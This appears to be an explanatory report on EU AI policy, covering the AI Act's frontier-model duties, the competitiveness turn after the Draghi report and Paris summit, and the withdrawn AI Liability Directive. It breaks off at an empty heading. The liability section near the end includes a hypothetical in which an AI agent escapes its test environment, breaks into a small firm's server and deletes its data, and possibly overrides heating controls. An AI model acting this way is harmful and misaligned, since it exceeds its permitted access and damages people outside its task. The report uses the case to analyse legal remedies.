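# Whether the EU's competitiveness turn weakened its frontier AI safety agenda

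## The EU's rules for the most powerful AI models

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, bans some uses of artificial intelligence, regulates others, and places separate duties on the companies that build the most capable models. Those duties form the core of the EU's frontier safety agenda, meaning the rules, institutions and diplomacy aimed at large-scale harm from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). From late 2024 EU policy shifted towards investment, simpler rules and lighter burdens on companies. After this competitiveness turn the EU dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI and postponed some of the AI Act's obligations, though not those on frontier models. Whether the turn weakened the frontier safety agenda depends on several instruments, which had different targets and were at different stages when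 policy shifted.

### Who makes EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, can amend a proposal and must both adopt the same text. For the AI Act, this took a little over three years from the Commission's proposal in 2021. According to European Sources Online's chronology, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and the two reached an informal deal that December. Both had formally approved the Act by 21 May 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

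The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. A directive, the form the Commission chose for the liability law, takes effect only through national laws that each state must pass. The Commission can change certain details of the AI Act after adoption through "delegated acts", which stand unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

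Changing anything else requires a new law and the involvement of all three institutions. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), followed this process. The Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the rules it postponed would have started to apply.

### Sorting AI by use

Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A provider's obligations depend on what its system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Eight were in the original law, and the Digital Omnibus added the ninth, which covers AI that generates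 child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

High-risk AI systems are the next category below the bans. Some are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as the software in robot-assisted surgery. Others appear on a list of sensitive uses that includes exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs, control the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots, which must make clear that the user is not talking to a person, and to deepfakes, which need a label. All other AI systems are free of obligations. When the European Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this last group, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* repeats that figure.

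Sorting AI systems by use works badly for a model that has no particular use. The same large language model can run a homework helper and a hiring tool, and someone can also use it directly to do harm. The Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter for such models. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The chapter's requirements apply to the model itself, whatever anyone later builds with it.

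The chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. When the Commission published this guidance in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that computing threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Safety duties aimed at preventing catastrophe apply only to the next tier up, models that carry systemic risk.

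### When a model has systemic risk

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, mentions models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and autonomous models that people fail to control.

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model gets this label if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

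Ten to the power of 25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations a second would take about 116 days to perform that many. In early 2025 the Commission put the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros, based on a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones despite the computation used to train it. If the Commission rejects that argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so a failed objection does not delay them. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission looks at other signs of capability and impact. These include the number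 of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles, according to RTR, an Austrian regulator.

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A company can count operations before anyone has tested the model, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as technology advances. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Article 51 obliges the Commission to update the threshold when the state of the art requires it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

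An old compute threshold can include models well behind the frontier and miss a very capable model trained with little compute, unless the Commission designates it. The legal class of models with systemic risk therefore overlaps with frontier AI but is not identical to it, and is probably now the broader category.

Providers that offer a model in the EU have the same duties wherever they are based. Providers of models that are free to download under an open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

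It is less settled whether the Act covers a model that a company keeps for its own use. The Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. But the duties to notify the Commission and assess systemic risks both extend into development, and the Commission also considers a model to be on the market when a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may therefore cover models that outsiders never get to use.

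### The duties under Article 55

Providers of models with systemic risk have four duties under Article 55, on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
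- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
- They must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure behind it, with adequate cybersecurity.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, lawmakers wanted a company's own testers or independent ones to evaluate its models, especially before their first release. They also wanted work on risks to continue after release.

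Article 55 is worded broadly, with no list of dangerous capabilities and no level of risk at which a company must stop. Providers do not need a licence; they test their own models and can release them without the Commission's consent. How much the rules constrain providers therefore depends on how the general terms are spelled out and whether anyone checks compliance.

For now, most of the detail on how providers can meet these duties comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Harmonised standards would carry more weight, because a company that follows these European technical standards is legally presumed to comply. But the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing. A provider that uses neither the code nor harmonised standards has to convince the Commission that its own methods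 are adequate. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties by demanding information and imposing fines.

### The timetable of 2024

Lawmakers scheduled the Act to take effect in stages over three years. The dates below are the original ones, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and *Article 113*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the 2024 wording.

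| Original date | What was to start |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; definitions; staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55; EU and national supervisory bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk rules for the listed sensitive uses; transparency duties; enforcement, including fines on model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products; duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

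From August 2025 to August 2026, the providers of the most powerful models had legal duties, but nobody could punish them for neglecting those duties. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page describes that year as one of "technical compliance dialogues" between the AI Office and the companies. The gap was already in the 2024 text of the AI Act, so later pressure for lighter rules can't have caused it.

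The Digital Omnibus moved the two dates when the rules for high-risk AI systems take effect to December 2027 and August 2028. It left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, and its only change to the chapter on general-purpose models concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The duties for these models stayed on their original timetable, as the National Law Review also notes.

### Three meanings of "AI safety"

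European debates about "AI safety" conflate three layers of protection that have little in common legally. An employer's use of a tool built on a frontier model to screen job applicants illustrates two of them. Article 55 covers the risk that the underlying model could help somebody make a pathogen or slip out of its developer's control. The duty lies with the model's developer, and the AI Office supervises it. The high-risk rules cover whether the screening tool treats applicants fairly and whether a human can overrule it. They apply to the tool's provider and to the employer, and national authorities do most of the supervising.

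An applicant who wants damages must go to court and sue under a law other than the AI Act. The Act's recitals leave existing rights to compensation, such as those for defective products, unchanged. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped people harmed by AI prove their claims.

Delaying the rules on CV-sorting software does not in itself make any frontier model more dangerous. But a company that builds a high-risk system needs information from the maker of the model inside it, and the prospect of paying damages could make a frontier developer more careful than Article 55 alone would. A setback in high-risk rules or liability can therefore weaken frontier safety, but anyone who claims that it did needs to show how.

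### What would count as weakening

To say that the competitiveness turn weakened one of these instruments is to make a claim about the instrument and another about the cause.

An instrument is weaker if changes to its legal text, starting date, enforcement or reach abroad have made it less able to prevent or limit harm. Legislators can narrow, delete or postpone a duty. If the authority in charge lacks the staff or the will to use its powers, Article 55 could change little in practice even if its text and dates stay the same. The rules may also lose influence outside Europe, where companies have sometimes applied EU law worldwide and governments have copied it (the "Brussels effect"). The comparison is with the law as it stood in 2024. The liability directive never became law, so it has to be compared with the proposal, and whether the proposal would have passed also matters.

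The competitiveness turn caused a change only if the change would not have happened without it. The delay to the high-risk rules shows how hard this can be to establish. In the Digital Omnibus, legislators justified the delay by pointing to late technical standards and late national authorities. If those problems would have forced a postponement in any political climate, the turn explains little of the delay. But legislators write recitals to defend what they have already decided, so their stated reason isn't enough to establish the cause. Better evidence is whether the problem existed before late 2024, who asked for the change, and whether rules without that problem kept their original deadlines under the same pressure.

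## Why competitiveness moved to the centre of EU AI policy

In September 2023, while negotiators were still arguing over the AI Act, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former European Central Bank president and Italian prime minister, for a report on Europe's competitiveness. The report came out on 9 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The Draghi report on EU competitiveness*, five weeks after the Act entered into force. Von der Leyen therefore sponsored both the Act and the report that its critics like to quote, and she requested the report more than a year before Donald Trump won his second term.

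### Draghi's diagnosis

In *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), Draghi called slow growth an "existential challenge". At constant 2015 prices, the gap between American and European output grew from slightly more than 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. But adjusted for purchasing power, the gap is 12%, and the adjusted gap per person rose only from 31% to 34%. Draghi warned in a footnote that the figure for any single year is only indicative.

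Draghi attributed about 70% of the EU's gap with the US in GDP per person to lower productivity, and much of that to technology. Outside the main computing and communications sectors, productivity grew by 0.6% a year in Europe between 2000 and 2019, against 0.8% in the US. ANSA (2024) reported him saying that European productivity was slightly ahead if the high-tech sector was taken out of the American economy.

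Europe looked weakest in AI. American companies attracted 61% of funding for the world's leading AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and European ones 6%. American developers had made 73% of foundation models (large models that others build on) since 2017.

Draghi blamed regulation, but also a single market still divided along national borders, scarce venture capital, and public research money spread over too many fields. Of 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad. He wanted investment to rise by about five percentage points of GDP, several times what the postwar Marshall Plan provided. He also cited estimates that training a next-generation model could soon cost $1 billion, and $10 billion by the end of the decade. At those prices, most European developers could not afford to train a frontier model, whatever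 the AI Act required.

The AI Act can't have caused the gap, because most of Draghi's figures end in 2023 and no part of the Act applied until February 2025. His argument against the Act could only be about its future effects.

### What Draghi wrote about the AI Act

Draghi complained that the EU had around 100 laws aimed at technology, and that many of them dictate business practices in advance to prevent harms that may never occur. His example was the AI Act's frontier safety rules, which place extra requirements on general-purpose models above a computing threshold. He noted that some state-of-the-art models already exceeded that threshold. He did not mention the high-risk rules, which the EU later postponed, in that passage.

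Objecting that state-of-the-art models exceed the threshold is odd, because the rules are meant for the most advanced models. A threshold that none of them exceeded would have covered nothing. Draghi worried that only large companies, often from outside the EU, could afford to comply with European tech law, but the duties on models with systemic risk mostly fall on those companies. The objection becomes stronger over time as smaller developers cross the threshold, but that is a reason to raise the threshold and keep the duties.

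Elsewhere in the report Draghi was milder, calling the ambitions of the AI Act and of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, commendable but objecting to their complexity and overlap. He saw a trade-off between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment. Without lowering standards for consumers, he wanted simpler rules, uniform application of the GDPR across member states, and "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI under a regulator's supervision. His proposals for AI did not include repealing or postponing the Act.

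The complaint about overlap persisted. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), which briefs members of the Parliament, discussed it in November 2025 when explaining the background to the Commission's simplification of digital law.

### The Competitiveness Compass

In January 2025 the Commission turned Draghi's diagnosis into a programme for its five-year term, the Competitiveness Compass. In launch remarks published by IEU Monitoring (2025), the Commission called it "basically the translation of the Draghi report". The Compass took its three pillars from Draghi: closing the innovation gap, combining decarbonisation with competitiveness, and reducing dependence on other countries. Simplification applied across all three, with a target of cutting companies' administrative burden by at least a quarter.

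The European Commission argued that growth pays for everything else. It warned in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)30* (2025) that without higher productivity, Europe would have lower incomes, less welfare and a weaker position amid great-power rivalry. On this view, safety rules and competitiveness need not conflict. But a general target for cutting burdens doesn't distinguish unnecessary paperwork from tests for dangerous capabilities, so each rule now needed somebody to defend it.

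### The Paris summit

France convened the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, about two weeks after the Compass came out, with India as co-chair. It was the third in a series of summits that began with a focus on the dangers of frontier AI.

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, and 16 companies promised that by the Paris summit they would publish frameworks for managing such risks. The companies agreed to define when a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that point.

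The French organisers chose a wider agenda. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Trust in AI is the closest of these to the subject of the earlier meetings.

In the Paris statement, the signatories committed to wider access to AI, to open, ethical and trustworthy systems, to avoiding market concentration, to good outcomes for workers and to lower energy use. They praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. They listed "safe" among the qualities that AI should have, but did not repeat the warning of catastrophic harm or take the Seoul work on risk thresholds any further.

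According to ANI (2025), 58 countries signed the text, along with the EU and the African Union. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. A British government spokesperson complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The American position was nearly the opposite, and the best guide to it is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave on the second day.

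The meeting disappointed safety researchers and at least one head of a frontier lab. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report* that the Bletchley summit had commissioned, said it had missed the chance to take the risks seriously. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity, and said governments needed to show more urgency about security risks and about how fast the technology was moving.

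Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance for turning attention away from safety, the focus of the British and Korean summits.

### Vance's speech

Vance opened by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he also warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that restricting AI now would protect the companies already in the lead. He said he was glad to see a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the summit's conversations.

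He attacked two European laws by name: the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and the GDPR. He said that the GDPR imposed heavy legal costs on small firms and that some had blocked European users. He also said that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American tech companies and that America would not accept it. His objection to precaution also applies to the AI Act, but his specific complaints were about content moderation and data protection.

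Listeners took Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit as an attack on the whole European approach. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, described it as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised it for rejecting precautionary regulation. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who was in Paris, was less struck by the warning against overregulation, which his *Emergency blog post* counted among the themes people had expected.

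### InvestAI

Von der Leyen spoke immediately after Vance (Fortune, 2025). In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she called the meeting the third "Summit on AI safety", a label that the organisers had dropped and Vance had just mocked. She defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones and said that safety was in the interest of business. She also conceded that the EU had to cut red tape and promised that it would.

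The main new announcement in von der Leyen's speech was InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI in Europe. Of this, €150 billion was pledged by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of some 60 companies that included Airbus, Siemens, Mercedes and Spotify, according to The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen launches EU's AI plan with €200 billion in investment*. The EU would add the other €50 billion, including €20 billion for a fund to build four "gigafactories", computing centres for training very large models. Each would hold around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as the "AI factories" that the EU was already setting up around its public supercomputers.

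Even the EU's contribution was not all new public money. The European Commission said in *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) that the first funds would come from existing programmes, such as Horizon Europe for research, and that the EU budget would absorb some of the risk for other investors.

The formal call for bids came almost 18 months later, on 30 July 2026, by which time the plan had grown to seven sites. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* puts the hoped-for funding at more than €10 billion of public money, including matching funds from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion of this was committed, as Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, and the sites would still use American chips.

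InvestAI made the Commission a backer of frontier models as well as their supervisor, though it did not weaken the safety rules themselves. If a developer trains a model with systemic risk at a gigafactory, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, will have to police a project that the Commission funded and declared a success in advance.

### How far Paris was the EU's doing

France picked the summit's name, topics and guests. The EU was a participant, though an active one. The Commission told the Council in November 2024 that it intended to join the summit and endorse its statements, and on 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate them. In January the Commission showed drafts to national officials at three meetings, and the final version took account of their comments. The vote closed on 6 February with all delegations in favour (Council of the European Union, *End of written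 procedure*, 2025).

The EU shares responsibility for the statement. Its negotiators had three months' notice of the event and several weeks with the wording, and none of the 27 governments voted against a text that dropped the language of the Bletchley Declaration. However, the statement was explicitly non-binding and left every duty in Article 55 of the AI Act unchanged. The change of subject was mainly France's choice, but the EU went along with it and used the summit to present an investment plan.

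### From the AI Continent to Apply AI

The European Commission followed up in April 2025 with its *AI Continent Action Plan*, which set the goal of making Europe a global leader in AI. The plan covered computing infrastructure, data, skills, the use of AI in industry, and simpler regulation. To simplify regulation, the Commission promised a help desk for companies with questions about the AI Act and opened a consultation on what they found difficult about it, but it changed no law. In *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, called the Commission's commitment to enforcement uncertain because the Act would not fully apply for another two years.

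The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 dealt with the use of AI. Draghi had found that 11% of European companies used AI, against a target of 75% for 2030. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* gives a figure of 13.5% a year later. Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, announced an "AI-first policy", under which companies and public bodies should consider using AI in every strategic decision. She also encouraged public bodies to buy European.

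She also announced EU-wide competitions to develop frontier models, and a research programme whose aims included "safe and secure frontier AI". Safety was still on the agenda, but mostly as a research topic and a selling point. She presented the AI Act as a rulebook that companies needed help to follow, and the new help desk and an online compliance checker were meant to provide that help.

### American pressure after Paris

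Ten days after Vance's speech, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations hit American companies. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice, which was the most direct American intervention against the frontier rules. In the trade deal that summer, the EU agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", while the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not negotiable. A few days later Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports over digital rules.

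In November 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to looser digital rules. In December the pressure became more personal. The US trade office named European companies it might retaliate against, including the French AI developer Mistral, and the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. Most of this pressure concerned platforms, competition law and taxes, and rules for frontier AI models were a side issue.

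### Diagnosis, pressure or lobbying

EU leaders may have changed course because Draghi persuaded them, because Washington pressed them, or because companies and national governments lobbied them until they gave in. All three probably played a part, but they began at different times and would have led the EU to relax different rules.

American pressure came too late to start the turn. Von der Leyen asked for Draghi's report 16 months before Trump took office, and the Compass appeared within days of his inauguration, too soon to be a response to it. Pressure could still have hastened what followed. For example, the Commission announced the likely withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive on the day of Vance's summit speech, though according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the proposal had looked shaky before the summit.

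Lobbying alone cannot explain the turn to competitiveness, because it began earlier. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, while Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha were campaigning against such rules. The three governments won some concessions, but the binding duties stayed in the AI Act. Similar demands had more success in 2025, so something besides the lobbying must have changed.

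Draghi's report is the obvious explanation, since it gave existing critics of the AI Act a respected authority to cite. Sixteen days after it appeared, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, used it to argue for changes to the Act. In *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), ITIF asked the EU to drop for large firms any rule it considered too onerous for small ones, and to write the Code of Practice together with industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the report's passage on the AI Act in its comments on the Code. The Commission's own plans also included companies, whose €150 billion pledge made up most of the InvestAI total.

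The choice of which rules to relax also counts against the American explanation. Frontier duties fall mostly on American companies, and Washington had objected to the Code in writing, so a Commission that was mainly trying to appease Trump would have relaxed those duties first. Instead it published the Code in July 2025 and kept the duties on schedule. It also fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, while the threats continued. The delay applied to the high-risk rules, which burden European manufacturers, banks and hospitals as well as foreign software companies. This is equally consistent with concern about the European economy and with lobbying by European industry. American pressure may have had more effect on how readily officials use their powers than on the law itself, and such an effect would be much harder to see.

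The evidence is less clear on whether Draghi's diagnosis or European lobbying had more influence. Legislators did not simply carry out his report, because its one example from the Act, the computing threshold, survived. Agence Europe's *Mario Draghi reiterates his call for acceleration of investment and simplification* reported his warning at a September 2025 conference that Europe was in "an even more difficult situation" than a year before. In the same speech he credited the Code and the Commission's guidelines with clarifying what model developers had to do, and shifted his criticism to the high-risk rules, calling for a pause until their drawbacks were better understood. European companies had asked for much the same in open letters that summer. Draghi and the lobbyists were making the same request by the time the Commission proposed the delay in November, so the delay alone doesn't show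 which of them influenced it.

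## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 to make it easier to win compensation in court for harm that an AI system caused. It listed the proposal for withdrawal on 11 February 2025, nine months before proposing to delay the high-risk rules, and formally withdrew the directive that October.

### What the proposal would have changed

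Without a contract to rely on, a victim who sues under ordinary national law usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault, that there was damage, and that the fault caused the damage. The European Commission argued that AI makes this harder because an opaque and partly autonomous system comes between the human mistake and the harm. A victim may be able to show that a program did the damage but not which decision by its developer made the program behave that way.

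The Commission left the meaning of "fault" and "damage" to national law. It proposed two measures to make claims easier to prove, both of which some national legal systems already had.

Article 3 would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about a high-risk AI system. Someone who had not yet sued would first have to ask the company and get a refusal, then give the court enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and it had to protect trade secrets. If a defendant ignored the order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant could show otherwise.

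Under Article 4, courts would have presumed that a company's mistake had affected its AI system's behaviour. The victim would still have had to prove that this behaviour caused the damage. They would also have had to prove the mistake, unless the court presumed it because the company had withheld evidence.

The presumption applied only if the mistake breached a legal duty directly intended to prevent that kind of damage, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system. Running a system outside its permitted area could qualify, for example, but failing to register it could not. A victim suing the provider of a high-risk system had to show a breach of specific AI Act requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action. The provider could avoid the presumption by showing that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence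 and expertise. The Commission hoped this would encourage companies to keep good records.

The proposal offered victims much less help when the AI system was not high-risk. Article 3 did not apply to such systems, and the presumption of causation applied only if the court found it "excessively difficult" for the victim to prove the causal link. Cristina Frattone argued on Verfassungsblog that this threshold was too vague to produce the same results across the EU. She also noted that a recital seemed to exclude cases in which the AI only advised a human decision-maker, although she thought the courts could have narrowed this exclusion.

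In 2022, the Commission presented the proposal as good for business and saw no need to choose between liability rules and competitiveness. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI named liability as their most relevant external obstacle. The Commission estimated that its preferred option would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, mainly by reducing the differences between 27 national systems. Frattone expected victims to benefit more than businesses, because the proposal changed procedure but not the substance of national law, so companies would still have needed lawyers in each country.

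### The law that did pass

On the same day in 2022, the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's 1985 law on defective products. That proposal became *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive. It applies only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026.

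Under this directive a victim has to prove that a product was defective, meaning less safe than people have a right to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove fault. The definition of a product now includes software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Companies cannot contract out of this liability.

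The revised Product Liability Directive contains rules to help victims prove their claims, much like those in the AI Liability Directive, and they are not limited to high-risk systems. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant fails to do so. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes the defect, the causal link or both, if the victim shows that they are likely.

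However, only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial losses. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. For software the manufacturer still controls, such as a model it runs on its own servers, the relevant time includes the whole period of control, so the defence becomes harder to use as knowledge advances.

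The withdrawn proposal would therefore have mattered most to victims outside these limits: companies, people who suffered discrimination or financial loss, and those with a claim against the user of an AI system rather than its manufacturer.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a lab outside the EU is testing an unreleased AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks on its own, and mistakenly leaves the test environment connected to the internet. The agent breaks into the server of a ten-person furniture maker in Slovenia and deletes its orders and designs, and the firm loses €80,000 in sales. The lab designed the agent for general office work, so it is not a high-risk system.

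The firm would normally sue under the tort law of the country where the damage occurred. It would have to prove that the lab was negligent, that the negligence let the agent attack, and that the attack caused the loss. The most useful records are on the lab's computers abroad, and Slovenian procedure would determine whether the firm could obtain them.

The AI Liability Directive would have helped the firm a little. Since the agent is not high-risk, the firm could not have used Article 3 to get the lab's records. It would have needed other evidence that the lab had breached a legal duty meant to prevent this kind of damage. The AI Act's duties on models with systemic risk might have qualified, but a court would have had to decide whether they protect individual victims. If the firm had proved such a breach, and the court had found the causal link excessively hard to prove, the court would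 have presumed that the open connection led to the attack. But that link is the easiest part of the firm's argument.

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the firm would get nothing, because it is not a natural person and it used the data for work. If the owner had stored family photographs on the same server, she could try to claim for those. The lab could reply that it had neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service in the EU, which is a complete defence. But if the lab had sold the agent and the agent had injured somebody, for instance by overriding the controls of a heating system, that person would have a claim without having to prove fault.

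In each of these situations, a victim who won against a lab with no assets in the EU would still need a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

### A slow file

The Parliament had called for AI liability rules in October 2020, in a resolution drafted by Axel Voss, a German MEP from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). It wanted operators of high-risk AI to face strict liability, which means paying for harm even without fault. The Commission chose a milder approach, easing the burden of proof for claimants and leaving strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years after the deadline for national laws implementing the directive. Voss became the Parliament's rapporteur for the directive, the member who steers a bill through.

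Part of the delay was deliberate, because the proposal borrowed its definitions from the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the file, reports that lawmakers suspended their work until they had adopted the Act. Governments also showed little interest. According to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, diplomats were indifferent from the start, and some questioned the need for separate rules once the product liability law was going to cover software. Nearly two years after the proposal, the law firm Linklaters reported in *EU AI Liability Directive on hold* that both the Parliament and the Council doubted whether the project was still suitable.

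The European Commission was still trying to save the directive in July 2024. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) mainly aligned the wording with the final AI Act. It separately listed a company's failure to monitor a high-risk system it uses, or to suspend the system when necessary, but the 2022 text had already covered that failure. Article 3 still applied only to high-risk systems, and the definitions still did not mention general-purpose models.

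On 19 September 2024, ten days after the Draghi report, the Parliament's research service published a study that instead recommended extending the directive to general-purpose models and other "high-impact" AI, and turning it into a broader law on software liability. Stieffatre's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported that the study also urged the Commission to take account of the Parliament's 2020 request for strict liability. This version of the directive would have mattered most for frontier AI, but it remained only a recommendation.

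Progress in the Council remained slow, and officials had held only preliminary discussions. Agence Europe's *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus* reported that work had been on hold for a time while Hungary chaired the Council in the second half of 2024. Poland, which took over in January 2025, made continuing the work a priority. On 21 January, Voss's assistant, Kai Zenner, published a timetable with a draft report on 4 June, amendments in July and votes in early 2026. MLex's *Timeline of EU's AI Liability Directive takes shape* called the schedule ambitious and said the file was languishing in the Council.

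Voss opened a six-week consultation on 3 February. Eight days later the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its annual work programme, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach.

The Parliament's internal-market committee then sided with the Commission. It issued an opinion calling the directive premature and unnecessary and asking the lead committee, legal affairs, to propose rejecting it. Sasdelli dates the opinion to 24 February, while the Parliament's file history lists it in May. Both dates are after the Commission's announcement, so the opinion cannot have prompted the withdrawal. The EPP, the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots backed the opinion. The EPP, Voss's own group, cited competitiveness and simplification.

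Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, wrote to the Commission asking it to revive the directive as part of that year's digital simplification package, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. The Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025. On 3 December the legal affairs committee decided against suing the Commission over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. Frattone had predicted that such a challenge would probably fail.

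### Why the Commission gave up

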